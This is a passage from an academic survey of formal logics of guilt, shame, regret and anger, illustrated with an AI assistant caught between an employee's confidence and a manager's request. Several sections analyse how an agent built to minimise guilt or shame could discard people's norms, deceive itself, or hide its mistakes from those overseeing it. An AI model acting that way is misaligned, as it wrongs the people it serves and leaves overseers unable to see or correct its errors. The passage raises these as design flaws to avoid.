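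The definition of reproach contains no unexpectedness clause. Steunebrink and colleagues object that in the earlier logic easy actions can never cause pride or shame, and they leave effort and responsibility to a separate account of intensity. Without the clause, the habitual thief can feel shame again. A parent whose child steals can also feel shame, because the new account allows people to be ashamed or proud of anyone they regard as part of the same unit as themselves. The new account handles belated shame no better than the old one. Steunebrink and colleagues admit that only perceiving something new can trigger an emotion, so someone whose changed standards lead them to condemn an act they have long known they committed has no trigger for shame.

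The greatest difference for norms is in the treatment of conflict. The skeleton has separate notions of praiseworthy and blameworthy, so one observer can judge the same action to be both. The assistant's true answer to the manager can be praiseworthy for its candour and blameworthy for the broken confidence, with no contradiction and no need to split it into consequences. An observer can therefore admire and reproach the assistant for it at the same time. The logic can represent this dilemma, though it does not determine which judgement should prevail.

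The third stage undoes much of this advantage. It contains goals but no standards, so it derives praise and blame from desirability. An agent considers an action praiseworthy if it believes the action is related to a consequence it desires, and blameworthy if it believes the action is related to an undesirable one. If a chess player's goal is to win with her queen still on the board, she considers her opponent's legal capture of the queen blameworthy and has grounds for anger. The required relation is also very weak. As Steunebrink and colleagues point out, it means only that the consequence came about at the same moment as the action. To the employee, a coworker who was making coffee when the manager learned of the illness is therefore as blameworthy as the assistant that revealed it.

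The same derivation underlies one of the main theorems. If an agent can achieve a goal by some action and believes that it can, then under a few assumptions about memory and determinism, it will have triggers for pride, joy and gratification after the action. The premises include no norms, so the thief who wanted the coat and got it also satisfies the conditions for pride.

Steunebrink and colleagues present the rules as provisional and suggest adding constraints once the logic can represent standards explicitly. But their rules only add actions to the set of blameworthy ones and never remove any. A standard that permits capturing queens could make the capture praiseworthy as well, but the opponent would still be blameworthy for it. To adapt the logic to social norms, one would have to drop the link from goals to blame and count an action as blameworthy when it breaks some norm and praiseworthy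 when it upholds one. One would also have to keep the norms as separate statements, because merging them into a single set of ideal worlds would turn the assistant's dilemma back into a contradiction.

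## Guilt, shame and regret: norms held by others and actions not taken

A single set of ideal worlds cannot represent both of the assistant's norms. *Coping with shame and sense of guilt* (Turrini, Meyer and Castelfranchi, 2009) avoids this problem by recording who holds each norm. It also defines guilt, which the OCC theory treats as a mixture of shame, regret and perhaps some further beliefs.

### Violations with an owner

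Their logic is a version of KARO with several agents. For each agent $j$ it has a statement $V_j$, which is true in every situation that is bad by $j$'s standards. $\mathrm{Sig}_{i,j}$ means that $j$ is a Significant Other for $i$, an agent whose standards $i$ has taken on as its own. People usually take on the standards of those they depend on or care about. The conditions for guilt and shame differ only in their last clause:

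$$\mathrm{Bel}_i\big(\mathrm{Sig}_{i,j} \wedge V_j \wedge \mathrm{Done}_i(\alpha) \wedge \mathrm{P}\,\langle i{:}\bar\alpha\rangle\neg V_j\big) \rightarrow \mathrm{Guilty}(i,\alpha,j)$$

$$\mathrm{Bel}_i\big(\mathrm{Sig}_{i,j} \wedge V_j \wedge \mathrm{Done}_i(\alpha) \wedge \mathrm{P}\,[i{:}\bar\alpha]V_j\big) \rightarrow \mathrm{Ashamed}(i,\alpha,j)$$

In both cases $i$ believes that it has just done $\alpha$, that $j$ is a Significant Other, and that the present situation violates $j$'s standards. $\mathrm{P}$ means "just before the latest action", and $\bar\alpha$ means refraining from $\alpha$ by doing anything else. Angle brackets mean that at least one way of refraining has the stated result, and square brackets mean that every way does. So $i$ is guilty if it believes that refraining could have avoided the violation, and ashamed if it believes that refraining would not have helped.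 An agent that is unsure which is true meets neither condition.

This follows work by Castelfranchi and Maria Miceli, on which guilty people think they have the power to do harm and ashamed people think they are inadequate. Turrini and colleagues also list what people feel when the norm belongs to only some of those involved:

| Who holds the norm | $i$ thinks it had the power to avoid the breach | $i$ thinks it was inadequate |
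|---|---|---|
| $i$ and the others | Guilt | Shame |
| Only $i$ | Guilt towards oneself | Shame towards oneself |
| Only the others | Pride or loneliness | Pride or loneliness |
| Nobody | Indifference | Indifference |

"Pride" here means defiance, as in "it's none of your business", and is typical of people with high self-esteem. Those with low self-esteem are more likely to feel lonely or rejected.

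The formulas do not quite match the table. If only the others hold the norm, $V_j$ is true and $V_i$ is false, but the condition for guilt does not mention $V_i$. Someone also counts as a Significant Other if they share just one standard with the agent. Under these formulas, a man who has adopted his father's views on honesty but not on haircuts therefore feels guilty about a haircut his father disapproves of. Adding $V_i$ to both conditions would fix this. The logic could then describe a pupil who knows the dress code but does not care about it, which the logic of Adam and colleagues could not.

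### Guilty either way

In the office case, let $a$ be the assistant, $e$ the employee and $m$ the manager. The illness is the reason for the delay, and $k$ again means that the manager knows about the illness. Suppose the employee's standards are violated exactly when $k$ is true. Suppose also that the manager expects the true reason, so the manager's standards are violated exactly when $k$ is false. Both people are Significant Others for the assistant, which can disclose the illness or withhold it.

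- If the assistant discloses, $V_e$ is true. It believes that withholding would have avoided this, so $\mathrm{Guilty}(a,\mathit{disclose},e)$ holds.
- If it withholds, $V_m$ is true. It believes that disclosing would have avoided this, so $\mathrm{Guilty}(a,\mathit{withhold},m)$ holds.

The assistant is guilty toward someone whatever it does. This conflict led to a contradiction with the $\mathrm{Idl}$ operator, but it doesn't here, because $V_e$ and $V_m$ are separate statements and exactly one of them is true in each outcome. If the assistant has fully adopted both sets of standards, $V_a$ is true in both outcomes, so both are bad by its own standards. The models of Turrini and colleagues also allow this.

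The logic does not specify what the assistant should do. A situation either violates someone's standards or does not, so breaking a confidence counts as much as giving an unhelpful answer.

The models require that whenever $V_j$ is true, $j$ believes that it is true, which is hard to accept in this setting because it means nobody can violate the employee's standards without her noticing. If the assistant secretly tells the manager, she immediately believes $V_e$, and hence that the manager knows. Similarly, a manager who hears an invented reason immediately believes that it is not the true one. The logic thus rules out successfully lying to anyone whose standards forbid it. Little would be lost by dropping the constraint, since guilt depends on what the offender believes about $V_j$, not on what $j$ believes.

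### Guilt and shame about the same act

Turrini and colleagues state as a theorem that an agent cannot be both guilty and ashamed about the same act toward the same person, but this does not follow from the printed conditions. They describe $\mathrm{Guilty}$ and $\mathrm{Ashamed}$ as abbreviations, but their semantics treats both as basic statements that a model can make true at any world. The conditions are also one-way implications, so they determine when an agent must feel guilty but never when it must not. A model in which the agent is guilty and ashamed at every world satisfies both conditions. An agent that feels guilty about everything would also meet the specification.

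The theorem does follow if one replaces each arrow with "if and only if":

1. Suppose $i$ is both guilty and ashamed about $\alpha$ toward $j$. Then $i$ believes both $\mathrm{P}\,\langle i{:}\bar\alpha\rangle\neg V_j$ and $\mathrm{P}\,[i{:}\bar\alpha]V_j$.
2. Every situation has exactly one immediate past, so both statements are about the same earlier moment.
3. At that moment, some way of refraining would have avoided the violation and every way would have led to it, which is impossible.
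4. Beliefs are consistent in this logic, so $i$ cannot believe this.

The theorem complicates the paper's main example, in which President Clinton admitted to his relationship with Monica Lewinsky and spoke of both embarrassment and sole responsibility. Guilt toward one person is compatible with shame toward another, even about the same act, so Turrini and colleagues separate Clinton's role as husband from his role as president. In their analysis, he feels guilty toward his family as a husband, about something he could have avoided, and ashamed before the American people as president, because he lacks integrity and cannot get it back.

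Adam and Longin (2013), in *Shame*, do not accept that ashamed people believe they had no alternative. Clinton could hardly have believed that every other course of action would have led to the same relationship. He may have thought he lacked the moral strength to choose differently. They also suspect that people tell themselves "I could not have avoided it" because they are ashamed, which would make the belief a way of coping with shame and not a cause of it.

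### Four ways to stop feeling guilty

Coping is whatever an agent does to remove or reduce an emotion. Dastani and Lorini, in *A logic of emotions*, analyse how hope, fear, joy and distress influence behaviour, but none of those four requires a norm. Turrini and colleagues describe four responses to guilt:

- *Repair.* The agent attends to the injured person and tries to make amends.
- *Excuse.* It comes to believe that it could not have avoided the violation.
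- *Denial.* It comes to believe that there was no violation ("it was not that bad").
- *Elimination.* It stops treating the injured person as a Significant Other.

They associate repair and excuses with low self-esteem, and denial and elimination with high self-esteem. Only the last three responses appear in their formal rules. The rule for excuses, for instance, is

$$\mathrm{Low}(i) \wedge \mathrm{Bel}_i V_j \wedge \mathrm{Guilty}(i,\alpha,j) \rightarrow [\mathit{deliberate}_i]\,\mathrm{Bel}_i\,\mathrm{P}\,[i{:}\bar\alpha]V_j$$

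Under the rule for low self-esteem, an agent that feels guilty believes, after deliberating, that refraining would have made no difference. The rule for high self-esteem is weaker than the prose around it, because it requires only that the agent *can* eliminate $j$ or believes that no violation occurred. The logic specifies only ways of coping that take place in the guilty agent's own mind. It has no rule for repair, which is the only response that would help the employee.

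Excusing itself does not relieve a guilty agent. The belief that refraining would have made no difference is what distinguishes shame from guilt, so the excuse turns guilt into shame. An ashamed agent with low self-esteem then copes by giving up the belief that it was incapable. If that rule applies to the past act, as it seems to, it restores the condition for guilt. An agent that followed both rules would alternate between guilt and shame indefinitely.

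Elimination works better. After $i$ eliminates $j$, no situation is bad for $i$ because of $j$, and all other facts stay the same. The situation may still be bad because of someone else, so in a group of $n$ agents, $i$ may have to eliminate up to $n$ of them. Agent $i$ can also *welcome* a new Significant Other, after which whatever violates that agent's standards also violates $i$'s own. By eliminating one Significant Other and then welcoming another, $i$ can replace a strict authority with a lenient one.

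### An agent told to minimise guilt

Suppose an engineer reads the conditions as "if and only if" and builds the assistant to minimize its guilt. After disclosing the illness, the assistant can end its guilt by eliminating the employee, even though the manager still knows and the employee has still been wronged. It can also eliminate her beforehand and never feel guilty.

The incentive to do so is greatest when norms conflict. If one available action breaks no norm, the assistant can avoid guilt by taking it. In the office case, both actions leave it guilty toward someone, so it can avoid guilt only by deceiving itself or disregarding one of the two people. An agent with this objective would therefore tend to lose its norms in the cases that call for judgement.

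The same loophole exists when guilt is a number. Lorini (2017), in *A Formal Theory of Moral Agents*, defines it for games as

$$\mathrm{Guilt}_i(s) = \kappa_i \times \Big(\max_{s'_i} I(s'_i, s_{-i}) - I(s)\Big)$$

Here $s$ lists what everyone did, $I(s)$ measures how ideal the outcome is, and $s_{-i}$ is the other players' choices, which are held fixed. The bracket is the amount by which $i$ could have improved the outcome, and $\kappa_i$ is how sensitive $i$ is to the norm. The agent subtracts its guilt from its ordinary payoff. An agent that can adjust its own $\kappa_i$ will set it to zero whenever guilt would reduce its payoff.

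Lorini applies this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a fairness norm that measures how ideal an outcome is by its lowest payoff. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Defecting against a cooperator reduces the lowest payoff from 3 to 0, so it is worth $5 - 3\kappa$. A player with $\kappa$ above $2/3$ therefore prefers to cooperate with a cooperator. The formula also assigns guilt of $\kappa$ to the exploited player, who could have raised the lowest payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too, though few people would say that the victim has anything to feel guilty about.

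An engineer could partly close the loophole by making the agent judge every option by its present standards, including the option of changing them. The assistant would then count the leaks that would follow from eliminating the employee as violations, which would give it a reason not to eliminate her. Forbidding elimination altogether would go too far, because an assistant should be able to stop deferring to someone who turns out to be impersonating the manager. Excuses and denial would need a separate safeguard, such as a rule that the agent changes its beliefs only in response to evidence, never to feel better.

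### The power to have prevented something

Guilt and shame both depend on what would have happened if the agent had refrained, and the logic of Turrini and colleagues allows too many possibilities. When an agent in their models refrains from an action, everyone else may act differently too. In the earlier example, the assistant sends a calendar reminder just as the employee's sister rings the manager with the news. In one of the situations where the assistant sends no reminder, the sister does not ring either. Refraining could therefore have avoided the violation, and if the assistant knows this, the logic counts it as guilty about the reminder.

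Shame is then rare, because it requires that the violation would have happened whatever anyone else did. Suppose a clerk can't finish a report on time but believes a colleague might have stepped in. By these conditions he feels guilt and not shame, although this seems to be a clear case of inadequacy.

STIT logic, the logic of "seeing to it that", holds other people's choices fixed. It comes from the formal philosophy of the 1990s. Its models contain all the possible outcomes of a moment, and each agent's choice rules some of them out. $[J]\varphi$ means that the choices of group $J$ guarantee $\varphi$ whatever everyone else does. In 2009 Lorini and Schwarzentruber, in *A Logic for Reasoning about Counterfactual Emotions*, used it to define "$J$ could have prevented $\chi$":

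$$\mathrm{CHP}_J\,\chi := \chi \wedge \neg[\mathit{AGT} \setminus J]\chi$$

$\mathit{AGT}$ is the set of all agents. The formula means that $\chi$ is true and that the choices of everyone outside $J$ did not guarantee it. In their example, two people look after a plant that needs water from exactly one of them:

| | Second person waters | Second person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| First person waters | Plant dies | Plant lives |
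| First person does nothing | Plant lives | Plant dies |

Each could have prevented the plant's death by doing nothing if both water it, or by watering it if neither does, so the operator covers omissions as well as actions. Under this operator, the assistant is also not to blame in the reminder case, because the sister would have rung anyway.

Regret and its positive counterpart, rejoicing, add desire and knowledge ($\mathrm{K}_i$):

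$$\mathrm{Regret}_i\,\chi := \mathrm{Des}_i\,\neg\chi \wedge \mathrm{K}_i\,\mathrm{CHP}_i\,\chi \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Rejoice}_i\,\chi := \mathrm{Des}_i\,\chi \wedge \mathrm{K}_i\,\mathrm{CHP}_i\,\chi$$

Each outcome is either good for $i$ or not, and $\mathrm{Des}_i\,\chi$ means $i$ knows $\chi$ is true in all the good ones. The journal version, *A logic for reasoning about counterfactual emotions* (2011), also covers disappointment. In both versions, Lorini and Schwarzentruber restrict the language so that a computer can always determine whether a formula is satisfiable, which is impossible for full STIT with groups.

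These definitions have odd consequences in hard cases. If $i$ knows that no outcome is good, then every statement is true in all the good ones, and $i$ finds everything desirable. Suppose an outcome is good for the assistant only if it satisfies both the employee and the manager, and no outcome does. When the assistant discloses the illness, it both regrets and rejoices that the manager knows. Regret also requires knowledge, and nobody can know something false, so a mother who wrongly thinks she could have prevented her son's accident does not regret it by this definition, even if she says she does.

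### Hindsight and shared responsibility

Lorini and Schwarzentruber illustrate regret with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses rock against paper regrets losing, because scissors would have won. Every loser has grounds for regret, since another move would always have won. This standard seems right for regret but too harsh for guilt, because the loser could not have known which move would win.

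*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) offers one way to separate the two. An agent has no excuse for an outcome if it could have prevented that outcome with a strategy that dominates the one it used. Roughly, one strategy dominates another if it is a better way to avoid the outcome whatever the environment does. No move dominates another in rock-paper-scissors, so the loser has an excuse.

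Lorini, Longin and Mayor (2014), in *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution*, instead distinguish three kinds of knowledge: what an agent knows before it chooses, after it chooses but before it learns what others chose, and once all choices are public. Suppose the assistant sends the manager a routine table of everyone's workload, the sister mentions a hospital on the same day, and the manager puts the two together. Once all choices are public, the assistant knows that it could have prevented this by holding back the table, but it did not know this when it sent the table. With separate operators for knowledge at the two times, one can let the assistant regret the result whether or not it knew in advance, and count it as guilty only if it did.

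Holding other people's choices fixed also has a drawback. Suppose the assistant discloses the illness at the same moment as the sister rings with the same news. Neither could have prevented the manager from knowing, because the other was telling the manager anyway, so by the STIT definition neither can regret it. Turrini and colleagues' condition makes the assistant guilty, which is surely closer to what the employee would think. Each approach therefore gives the wrong answer in one of the two cases with the sister.

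The assistant and the sister could have prevented the leak together, so responsibility may belong to the pair. Lorini, Longin and Mayor extend their analysis to collective responsibility and collective guilt to cover such cases. Turrini and colleagues similarly hold that two agents can be guilty as a pair when neither is guilty alone, for example when it would have taken both to avoid the damage. But when a pair is ashamed, each member is ashamed too, because if two agents could not have avoided something together, neither could have avoided it alone.

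But defining collective guilt as the power to prevent an outcome would implicate too many people. Lorini and Schwarzentruber prove that if a group could have prevented something, so could every larger group that contains it. The assistant, the sister and an unrelated stranger, as a group, could therefore also have prevented the leak. One natural remedy would be to consider only the smallest groups that had this power.

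### Shame before an audience

Adam and Longin leave ability out of shame altogether, since people can be ashamed of their origins or the colour of their hair. They start from an analysis by Castelfranchi and Isabella Poggi, whose example is a doctor ashamed in front of a patient because he has not heard of a new medicine. With a correction to the last clause, where the printed formula refers to an unspecified agent $j$ and not to the group, their definition is:

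$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Shame}_i(G,\varphi,p_i) :=\;& \mathrm{Bel}_i\,\mathrm{MBel}_G\,\varphi \;\wedge\; \mathrm{Bel}_i\,\mathrm{MBel}_G(\varphi \rightarrow \neg p_i)\\ &\wedge\; \mathrm{Bel}_i\,\mathrm{MBel}_{G\cup\{i\}}\,\mathrm{NStand}_{G\cup\{i\}}\,p_i \;\wedge\; \mathrm{Goal}_i\,\mathrm{Bel}_G\,p_i\end{aligned}$$

$\mathrm{MBel}_G$ stands for mutual belief, in which everyone in group $G$ believes something, believes that everyone in $G$ believes it, and so on. $\mathrm{NStand}$ marks a standard that matters to the people concerned, and $p_i$ is a quality of $i$, such as being a good doctor. The doctor thinks his patient has noticed his ignorance ($\varphi$) and takes it as the mark of a bad doctor. He also thinks they both consider it important to be a good doctor, and he wants his patient to think well of him.

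The doctor need not agree that his ignorance makes him a bad doctor. Similarly, a boy can be ashamed of his tidy room in front of his friends if he thinks they find tidiness uncool, even though he disagrees. The same room causes him no shame in front of his brother, whose opinion he does not care about. The definition thus includes beliefs about other people's beliefs, which a social norm seems to require.

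The arrow in the second clause is too weak, because "$\varphi \rightarrow \neg p_i$" is true whenever $\neg p_i$ is. If the boy thinks his friends agree that he is uncool, for whatever reason, then every fact they all believe satisfies the clause. If they all believe it is raining, for example, the definition implies that he is ashamed that it is raining. A stronger conditional, meaning that $\varphi$ is *why* he lacks the quality, would avoid this.

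Adam and Longin suggest that an agent averse to shame should foresee it and adopt the goal of making one of the conditions for shame false. The boy could make his room messier before his friends arrive. But concealment would also work, and Adam and Longin's own example of such a goal is to prevent the facts from being revealed. For an AI system that people are supposed to oversee, this is worse than dropping a norm, because it gives the system a reason to hide its mistakes from the people whose opinion it values most.

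### Apologies, thanks and reproaches

Guiraud, Longin and colleagues (2011), in *The face of emotions*, combine the power to prevent with norms. They call $i$ *responsible* for $\varphi$, written $\mathrm{Resp}_i\,\varphi$, if $\varphi$ is true and $i$ could have ensured that it was false, given what the others did. An agent's goals and ideals then yield eight emotions:

| | $i$ believes that $i$ is responsible for $\varphi$ | $i$ believes that $j$ is responsible for $\varphi$ |
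|---|---|---|
| $i$ wants $\varphi$ | Rejoicing | Gratitude |
| $i$ wants $\neg\varphi$ | Regret | Disappointment |
| $\varphi$ is ideal for $i$ | Moral satisfaction | Admiration |
| $\neg\varphi$ is ideal for $i$ | Guilt | Reproach |

These definitions require belief, not knowledge, so the mother can regret an accident that she could not have prevented. They also do not involve expectations, so the habitual thief is guilty and his victims can reproach him. Each agent has its own ideals, and the employee's can conflict with the manager's, so the assistant can work out that one of them will reproach it whatever it does. The assistant cannot hold both ideals itself, because each agent's ideals have to be consistent. Turrini and colleagues' violation marks remain more expressive on this point.

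The main purpose of the logic is to define what the philosopher John Searle called expressive speech acts, such as thanking and apologising. $\mathrm{Exp}_{i,j,H}\,\varphi$ means that $i$ has expressed $\varphi$ to $j$ in front of an audience $H$. To thank someone is to express gratitude, and to reproach someone is to express reproach. An apology has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Apologizes}_{i,j,H}\,\varphi := \mathrm{Exp}_{i,j,H}\,\mathrm{Sadness}_i(\mathrm{Goal}_j\,\neg\varphi \wedge \varphi) \wedge \mathrm{Exp}_{i,j,H}\,\mathrm{Bel}_i\,\mathrm{Resp}_i\,\varphi$$

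The speaker expresses sadness that $\varphi$ is true when $j$ wanted it to be false, and the belief that the speaker itself is responsible. A speaker who expresses only the sadness is merely sorry *for* $j$, as when the assistant tells the employee that it is sorry she is ill. The formula contains no norm, so one can apologise for a harmless accident.

Expressing an emotion does not imply having it, so an auditor could establish from a transcript whether the assistant apologised after a breach without first settling whether it can feel guilt. Everyone in the audience believes that the speaker expressed the emotion, but people outside the audience need not. The assistant can therefore apologise to the employee in private without the rest of the office learning of the breach.

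Apologising to the manager is riskier. If the assistant apologises for withholding the reason for the delay, it expresses the belief that it is responsible for the manager not knowing the reason, and therefore that it could have shared it. A manager who had not suspected that the employee had confided in anyone may now guess that she did. If the assistant says only that it is sorry the manager has to plan without knowing the reason, it expresses sadness but not responsibility, and does not reveal that the employee confided in it.

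## Anger defined as a belief about blame

Anger usually concerns what somebody else could have done, whereas guilt and regret concern what one could have done oneself. *Other-Condemning Anger = Blaming Accountable Agents for Unattainable Desires* (Dastani, Lorini and colleagues, 2017) defines anger on this basis, following the psychologist Richard Lazarus. Lazarus analysed blame as the judgements that someone caused a frustrating event (accountability) and could have avoided causing it (control). On his theory, people who blame someone for a loss become angry if they also think they have a workable response. Without blame, the same loss is more likely to make them sad.

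In the paper's main example, a harbour robot, R1, is about to pick up a container when another robot, R2, takes it. R1 could usefully ask R2 to give it back, or report R2 to the harbour manager. Dastani and colleagues want robots to respond this way, without the bodily side of anger.

### Degrees of belief and reversible actions

The logic extends one that Dastani and Lorini designed in 2012 for a single agent. Each agent gives every world a degree of exceptionality, from 0 for the most plausible worlds up to a fixed maximum. An agent believes $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ is true in all the worlds of degree 0 that it cannot rule out. The strength of the belief is the degree of the least exceptional world in which $\varphi$ is false. If that world has degree 6, agent $i$ believes $\varphi$ with strength exactly 6, written $\mathrm{B}^6_i\,\varphi$. These degrees are ranks, not probabilities, and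 an agent believes a conjunction exactly as strongly as the part it believes less strongly.

Desires also have degrees, which can be negative. $\mathrm{AchG}^g_i\,\varphi$ means that $i$ has the goal $\varphi$ with strength $g$, where $\varphi$ must be a single basic fact or its negation.

Every action flips the truth value of one fact. An event $(j,a)$ consists of an agent and an action, and $[e]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ would be true after event $e$. Each event also has a reverse, $-e$, which flips the fact back, so $[-e]\varphi$ describes the situation before $e$. The models record which event has just happened and which events are available next, and this allows two stronger operators:

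- $\langle\!\langle e\rangle\!\rangle\varphi$ means that $e$ is available and $\varphi$ would be true after it.
- $\langle\!\langle -e\rangle\!\rangle\varphi$ means that $e$ has just happened and $\varphi$ was true before it.

In this logic, each moment has one past but can have more than one possible future, so one can return to the moment before an action and consider what else the agent could have done. The logic of Adam and colleagues doesn't allow this because its time is linear. As in their logic, everyone notices every event. Only one agent acts at a time.

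### Control, accountability and blame

An agent has control over $\varphi$ if some action available to it would leave the truth value of $\varphi$ as it is:

$$\mathrm{Control}_j\,\varphi := \Big(\varphi \wedge \bigvee_{e \in \mathit{Evt}_j}\langle\!\langle e\rangle\!\rangle\varphi\Big) \vee \Big(\neg\varphi \wedge \bigvee_{e \in \mathit{Evt}_j}\langle\!\langle e\rangle\!\rangle\neg\varphi\Big)$$

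$\mathit{Evt}_j$ is the set of events in which $j$ acts, and the large $\vee$ means "for at least one of them". An agent is accountable for $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ is true now and was false just before the agent's latest action:

$$\mathrm{Account}_j(a,\varphi) := \varphi \wedge \langle\!\langle -(j,a)\rangle\!\rangle\neg\varphi$$

Blame is a belief that combines the two:

$$\mathrm{Blame}^h_{i,j}(a,\varphi) := \mathrm{B}^h_i\big(\mathrm{Account}_j(a,\varphi) \wedge [-(j,a)]\,\mathrm{Control}_j\,\varphi\big)$$

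In words, $i$ believes with strength $h$ that $j$ has just made $\varphi$ true by doing $a$, and that $j$ could have done something else that would have left $\varphi$ false.

This gives good answers in the two cases with the employee's sister, each a counterexample to one of the earlier definitions. If the assistant sends a calendar reminder and the sister then tells the manager about the illness, only the sister's call changes what the manager knows, so the assistant is not accountable. If the assistant and the sister both tell the manager, one of them must do so first, and only that one is accountable. The other does not change what the manager knows, although the employee might still resent that betrayal of her confidence.

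### Two robots and a container

Plain anger, the kind that involves only two agents, has four conditions:

$$\mathrm{Anger}^l_{i,j}(a,\varphi,b) := \bigvee_{l=\mathrm{merge}(h,g)}\Big(\mathrm{AchG}^g_i\,\varphi \wedge \mathrm{Int}_i\,b \wedge \mathrm{Blame}^h_{i,j}\big(a,\neg\langle\!\langle (i,b)\rangle\!\rangle\varphi\big) \wedge \mathrm{B}_i\,\mathrm{Pos}_i\,\varphi\Big)$$

Agent $i$ has the goal $\varphi$, intends to do $b$ now, and blames $j$ for the fact that $b$ will no longer achieve $\varphi$. It also believes that $\varphi$ is still possible ($\mathrm{Pos}_i\,\varphi$), meaning that some action available to $i$ would be followed by $\varphi$. The function $\mathrm{merge}$ combines the strengths of the blame and the goal into the intensity $l$.

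Suppose all degrees run up to 10, and R1 wants the container with strength 8. It considers three worlds possible:

- Degree 0: R2 took the container and could have left it alone.
- Degree 6: R2 took it, but a fault left R2 with no other available action.
- Degree 9: R1's own gripper was broken, so R1 could not have picked up the container anyway.

R2 lacks control in the second world and is not accountable in the third, so the least exceptional world in which R2 is blameless has degree 6. R1 therefore blames R2 with strength 6. Dastani and colleagues suggest two ways to merge the numbers, an average and a product:

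| Case | Strength of blame | Strength of goal | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and its container | 6 | 8 | 7 | 48 |
| Weak suspicion, vital goal | 2 | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| Moderate suspicion, moderate goal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The average and the product rank the last two cases differently. With the average, an agent that wants something badly enough is quite angry even at someone it only faintly suspects. This would be a poor basis for sanctions, so the product seems safer. Dastani and Lorini, who proposed the same two functions in 2012, leave the choice to whoever applies the logic.

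These calculations assume that picking up a container can change several facts at once. If each action flipped only one fact, R1 could not be angry. When R1 does not hold the container, the only action that could give it the container in one step is the one that flips that fact, which is the action R1 intended. The third condition implies that R1 can no longer perform that action, but the fourth implies that it can. Dastani and colleagues suggest that R1 might get the container back by sending R2 a message, but R2 would then have to act too, and $\mathrm{Pos}$ covers only one step. They plan to allow more complex actions in future work.

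The definition also doesn't require the goal to be unmet. Suppose R1 wants a lamp on and intends to flip the switch, but R2 flips it first. R1's intended flip would now turn the lamp off, so R2 has prevented that flip from achieving the goal. R1 can keep the lamp on by doing something else, so the goal is still possible. R1 therefore meets every condition for being angry at R2 for turning on the lamp, even though R1 wanted it on. Adding the condition that $i$ believes $\varphi$ is false would exclude this case.

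The fourth condition causes a more serious problem, which would remain even with richer actions. In the office case, the employee wants her manager not to know about her illness. Once the assistant has disclosed it, she cannot make the manager forget, so her goal is out of reach. By this definition she is therefore not angry, however strongly she blames the assistant. Dastani and colleagues' opening example has the same problem. An author is about to upload a paper just before a deadline when the internet company cuts the connection without notice. The author writes an angry letter of complaint, even though it will not get the paper submitted.

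Lazarus required that the angry person have some viable response, such as complaining or retaliating. The formula instead requires that the original goal can still be achieved. *Start Your EM(otion En)gine* (2023), a design for video game characters, has a similar condition: a character becomes angry when an event rules out its best plan but leaves a worse plan for reaching the same goal. That definition leaves out blame, so a character could be angry at a landslide. For social norms, it would be better to keep blame and change the fourth condition to require that $i$ can do something that affects $j$.

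### Anger on someone else's behalf

People also get angry about wrongs done to others. Dastani and colleagues call this social anger and first define harm:

$$\mathrm{Harm}^n_{j,r}(a,\psi) := \mathrm{AchG}^n_r\,\psi \wedge \mathrm{Account}_j(a,\neg\mathrm{Pos}_r\,\psi)$$

Agent $j$ harms $r$ if $r$ has the goal $\psi$ and $j$ has just made it impossible for $r$ to achieve $\psi$. An onlooker $i$ is then socially angry under this condition:

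$$\mathrm{SAnger}^l_{i,j,r}(a,\varphi,\psi) := \bigvee_{l=\mathrm{merge}(m,n)}\Big(\bigvee_{b}\mathrm{Anger}^m_{i,j}(a,\varphi,b) \wedge \mathrm{B}_i\big(\mathrm{Harm}^n_{j,r}(a,\psi) \wedge (\varphi \rightarrow \psi)\big)\Big)$$

In the harbour, the onlooker is the manager, another software agent. Its goal $\varphi$ is that robots respect each other's autonomy, and $\psi$ is that R1 gets the container. If the manager blames R2 with strength 6 and holds its goal with strength 4, its plain anger is 5 using the average and 24 using the product. Merging these values with the strength of R1's goal, 8, gives social anger of 6.5 or 192. Using the average, the manager is slightly less angry than R1, which seems reasonable. Using the product, it is four times as angry, mainly because the calculation multiplies three numbers instead of two. The product also gives $\mathrm{merge}$ an invalid input,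 because 24 is off the original scale.

The norm of respecting autonomy appears in this formula only as one of the manager's goals. The implication $\varphi \rightarrow \psi$ is supposed to link the goal to R1's interests, but it is true whenever $\varphi$ is false. Suppose the manager cares only about a tidy yard, and R2 left straps on the ground when it took the container. The manager believes the yard is untidy, and so believes that if the yard is tidy, then R1 gets its container. If the other conditions hold, the manager counts as socially angry on R1's behalf, even though it cares only about the yard.

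Social anger also includes plain anger, so an onlooker can feel it only if the offender has blocked an action the onlooker intended. Under this definition, a passer-by whose plans the robber did not block cannot be angry at a robbery. Yet Dastani and colleagues say in their informal description that people can rightfully be angry about a wrong that does not directly frustrate their own goals.

It also follows that the victim and the onlooker cannot both be angry about the loss of the container if they agree on the facts. R1 is angry only if it believes it can still get the container, whereas the manager is angry on R1's behalf only if it believes R1 cannot. If the employee and a colleague both know her secret is out for good, only the colleague can be angry about it. A norm that people enforce together seems to need a definition of anger that lets them all be angry about the same loss.

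### Contempt, disgust and kinds of norm

*The Other-Condemning Moral Emotions* (Pankov, 2015), a thesis by one of the anger logic's authors, uses modal logic to specify when anger, contempt and disgust arise and how people typically cope with them. It relies on a hypothesis by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues that each of these emotions goes with a different moral code. They link anger to violations of autonomy, such as harming someone or infringing their rights; contempt to violations of community, such as neglecting duties to a group; and disgust to violations of divinity, such as defiling something pure or sacred.

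If the hypothesis is right, predicting how people will react to an action requires knowing what kind of norm it broke. The employee would be angry at the assistant for disclosing her illness, while people would feel contempt for a colleague who never does his share of the work. The 2017 definition of anger cannot make this distinction because it treats a norm as just another goal. Psychologists have studied contempt much less systematically than anger, so there is less evidence for testing a formula for contempt.

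*Other-Condemning Moral Emotions* (Dastani and Pankov, 2017) gives a partly formal version of the same three emotions and applies it to trolling on social media. It divides ways of coping by whether they change beliefs, goals or intentions.

### From appraisal to coping

This division goes back to the 2012 logic. Dastani and Lorini describe a robot that intends to move a heavy container, which takes a full battery, and then learns that its battery is only half charged. It is now certain that its plan will leave no container in place. Certainty counts as 10 on the scale used above, so if the robot minds this outcome with strength 6, its distress is 8 by the average. What it does next depends on whether the distress reaches a threshold and whether it believes it can prevent the outcome:

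- If it believes it can, it may drop its intention. It can then move a lighter container, for which half a charge is enough.
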